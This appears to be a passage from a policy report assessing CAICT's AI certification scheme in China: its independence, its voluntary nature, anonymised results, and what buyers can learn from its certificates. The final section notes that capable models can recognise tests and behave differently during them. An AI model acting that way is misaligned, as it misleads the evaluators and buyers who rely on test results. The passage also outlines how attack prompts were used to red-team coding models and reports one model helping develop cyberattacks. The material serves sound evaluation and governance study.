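Laboratories that compete for clients face this pressure from their rivals. CAICT's position is different because nobody else can issue a CAICT certificate, but companies can still choose not to seek one. CAICT probably has a lot of influence over the industry because it leads the AIIA alliance, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS. That influence makes CAICT less dependent on any one company, although it still needs the alliance's members to find its work useful.

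CAICT tests against written standards, which make it harder for an assessor to set lower requirements for a favoured client when they are public and specific. This safeguard is weaker for criteria such as "ease of use", which leave a lot to judgement. Outsiders also need the scores to check that assessors applied a standard properly, and CAICT usually does not publish them.

State ownership is another possible safeguard, since CAICT has no private shareholders pressing it to sell more tests. However, CAICT's catalogue describes the institute as both a think tank and a platform for industrial innovation and development. A state-owned institute whose job is to help an industry grow may still be reluctant to embarrass that industry's leading companies.

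CAICT also has a reputation to protect, and its public warning about people misusing its name suggests that it takes this seriously. Reputation works best as a check when outsiders can trace a failure to the assessor, so it is a weaker safeguard when the tests are narrow. If a certified chatbot gave dangerous advice, for example, CAICT could reasonably reply that it had tested the chatbot's range of functions and not its safety.

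*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on other kinds of certification to identify the conditions that make certificates accurate and lead companies to change their behaviour to get them. The table applies five of these conditions to CAICT's scheme for a more detailed assessment.

| Condition | How CAICT's certificates compare |
|---|---|
| Independent assessors | Separate from the applicant, but CAICT drafts standards with companies and sells advice |
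| Assessors gather their own evidence | Unclear for most tests |
| Assessment is continuous | Some certificates cover one product version; rules for retesting are unclear |
| Failing is costly | Low cost if nobody publishes the failure |
| The process is not too burdensome | Four to six weeks on average for datasets; unclear for other tests |

Because the scheme is voluntary, CAICT faces a trade-off in deciding whether to publish failures. Publishing every failure would make a pass more informative, but companies unsure of their products might not apply.

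Cihon and colleagues also describe two ways certification can go wrong. In symbol-substance decoupling, a product gets a certificate without meeting the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, the product meets the criteria, but the criteria do not serve the scheme's purpose. Without scores, it is hard to tell whether CAICT's assessments have the first problem. The second is easier to see, since trustworthiness is only one of six dimensions in the test of token services.

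Testing that applicants pay for may still work. Companies generally pay for their own audits under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Studies that Cihon and colleagues cite found that certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices in place, and that those practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and better-run companies may have been more likely to seek the certificate, but they are evidence against dismissing a certificate just because its holder paid for it.

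*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard of independence, under which the assessor has no conflict of interest with the AI industry. It warns that industry can capture even a separate certification body. Its remedies include public-interest governance, openness about methods and conflicts, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. CAICT would struggle to avoid conflicts of interest while companies help it write the tests. It could more easily meet the demand for openness, by publishing its fees, its pass rates and a list of the companies that helped draft each standard.

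### What CAICT found when it tested for risk

CAICT does publish unflattering results, but they come from its safety research, not company announcements. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models from three Chinese developers, according to ChinAI: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu and two models from DeepSeek.

| Risk rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
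| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The test covered the safety and security of models that write code, so a high rating does not mean that a model is dangerous in every use. CAICT describes its coding test set in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report it published in January 2026. It takes code from real open-source projects, turns it into risky examples, and combines these with attack prompts to produce malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of coding task and 13 methods of attack. CAICT does not say whether it used this version in July 2025, but the description gives a good idea of the approach.

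ChinAI's summary gives the number of models from each developer and the number at each rating, but not how each developer's models were rated. Only four models did better than medium, so even if all four were Alibaba's Qwen models, at least five of its nine were rated medium or worse. The totals don't show whether any DeepSeek or Zhipu models were rated that low, since all of either company's models could have been among the best four.

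It is unclear whether any of the three developers applied for this test. They may have, since CAICT recruits companies for its safety benchmark through AIIA. But all three release models that anyone can download, so CAICT could have tested them without asking. DeepSeek should therefore not be counted as a participant in CAICT's assessments just because CAICT tested its models.

The ratings also show how many failures a voluntary scheme can hide. If these 15 models had entered a certificate round that required a low or controllable rating, four would have passed and 11 would have failed. If only the successful companies announced their results, the public would have seen four certificates and no sign of the 11 failures. CAICT's real pass rates may be much higher or lower.

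### Results without names

The July ratings at least identify the developers. ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of the other results in its November 2025 safety report. In one case, CAICT reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released that year rose 200 percent when testers tried to induce it. That would mean the rate tripled, but the rise could be from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent. Without the starting rate or the model's name, a buyer can do little with the finding.

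CAICT's January 2026 report on hallucination, when a model makes things up, also does not name the models. It puts the rate above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for models that also handle other media such as images. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes results for fifteen models, with rates that were all above 10 percent but varied widely. A hospital choosing between two of these models would benefit most from knowing how their rates differ.

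DeepSeek's R1 is an exception because it was named. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, jointly tested the full-size version and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content security risk. Reasoning is the text a model produces while working towards an answer, so a filter that checked only the final answer could miss the problem. Naming R1 may have been easier because anyone can download it and repeat the test.

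CAICT may have good reasons to withhold names. Publishing a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and a company that expects public criticism may refuse to cooperate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its own weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, which it could avoid by saying little. For the same reason, a developer would be wary of a test that published its faults but not its rivals'.

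CAICT's business relationships could also play a part. In the January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their guidance and support, so some of the companies with an interest in how it reports its results also help with its reports. Companies that build models are an obvious source of expertise, and the thanks do not show that any of them asked for anonymity.

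Other testers withhold names too. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, anonymised the scores in its demo safety test for Chinese-language chat models. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the test is still under development. Withholding names is reasonable for a trial version, when a low score may reflect a flaw in the test. CAICT could make a similar case, since its January report admits that the industry has not agreed on how to test safety and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

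Evaluators can publish results for named models, though. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a later model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and described its overall performance on safeguards and security as mixed. CAISI had less reason than CAICT to protect the developer, but it may also have had a reason to look for faults in a Chinese competitor, so publishing the results does not make it neutral.

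Companies in China also disclose safety practices under a set of AI safety commitments that CAICT drafted through AIIA. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the commitments and 18 had published accounts of what they do, including how they organise safety teams and look for weaknesses in their models. A buyer can at least see which company is behind each account. But the companies are describing their own practices, and CAICT describes independent testing of these disclosures as a future step.

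### What a buyer can learn from a certificate

A certificate is useful to a buyer when its standard matches the buyer's needs, but it usually does not show how close the product came to failing or which parts of the test it did poorly on. A buyer could ask the supplier for a full test report, if CAICT produces one for that kind of product as it does for datasets. The supplier might withhold it to protect trade secrets, but should at least be able to give the name of the standard, the product version and the test date.

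Even a detailed report would have limits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that most AI testing examines a model's output under controlled conditions, while the results people care about also depend on who uses the system, for what purpose and with what supervision. Models and their users change after the test. The most capable models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result may be weaker evidence of a model's ordinary behaviour than it seems.

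These limits matter particularly to a company that buys a certified model and connects it to its own documents and software, because CAICT's certificate would not cover those additions unless the test included them. In its January report, CAICT advises organisations to test the whole system before launch, including the settings, any outside data and the filters that block harmful output, and to keep checking it afterwards.
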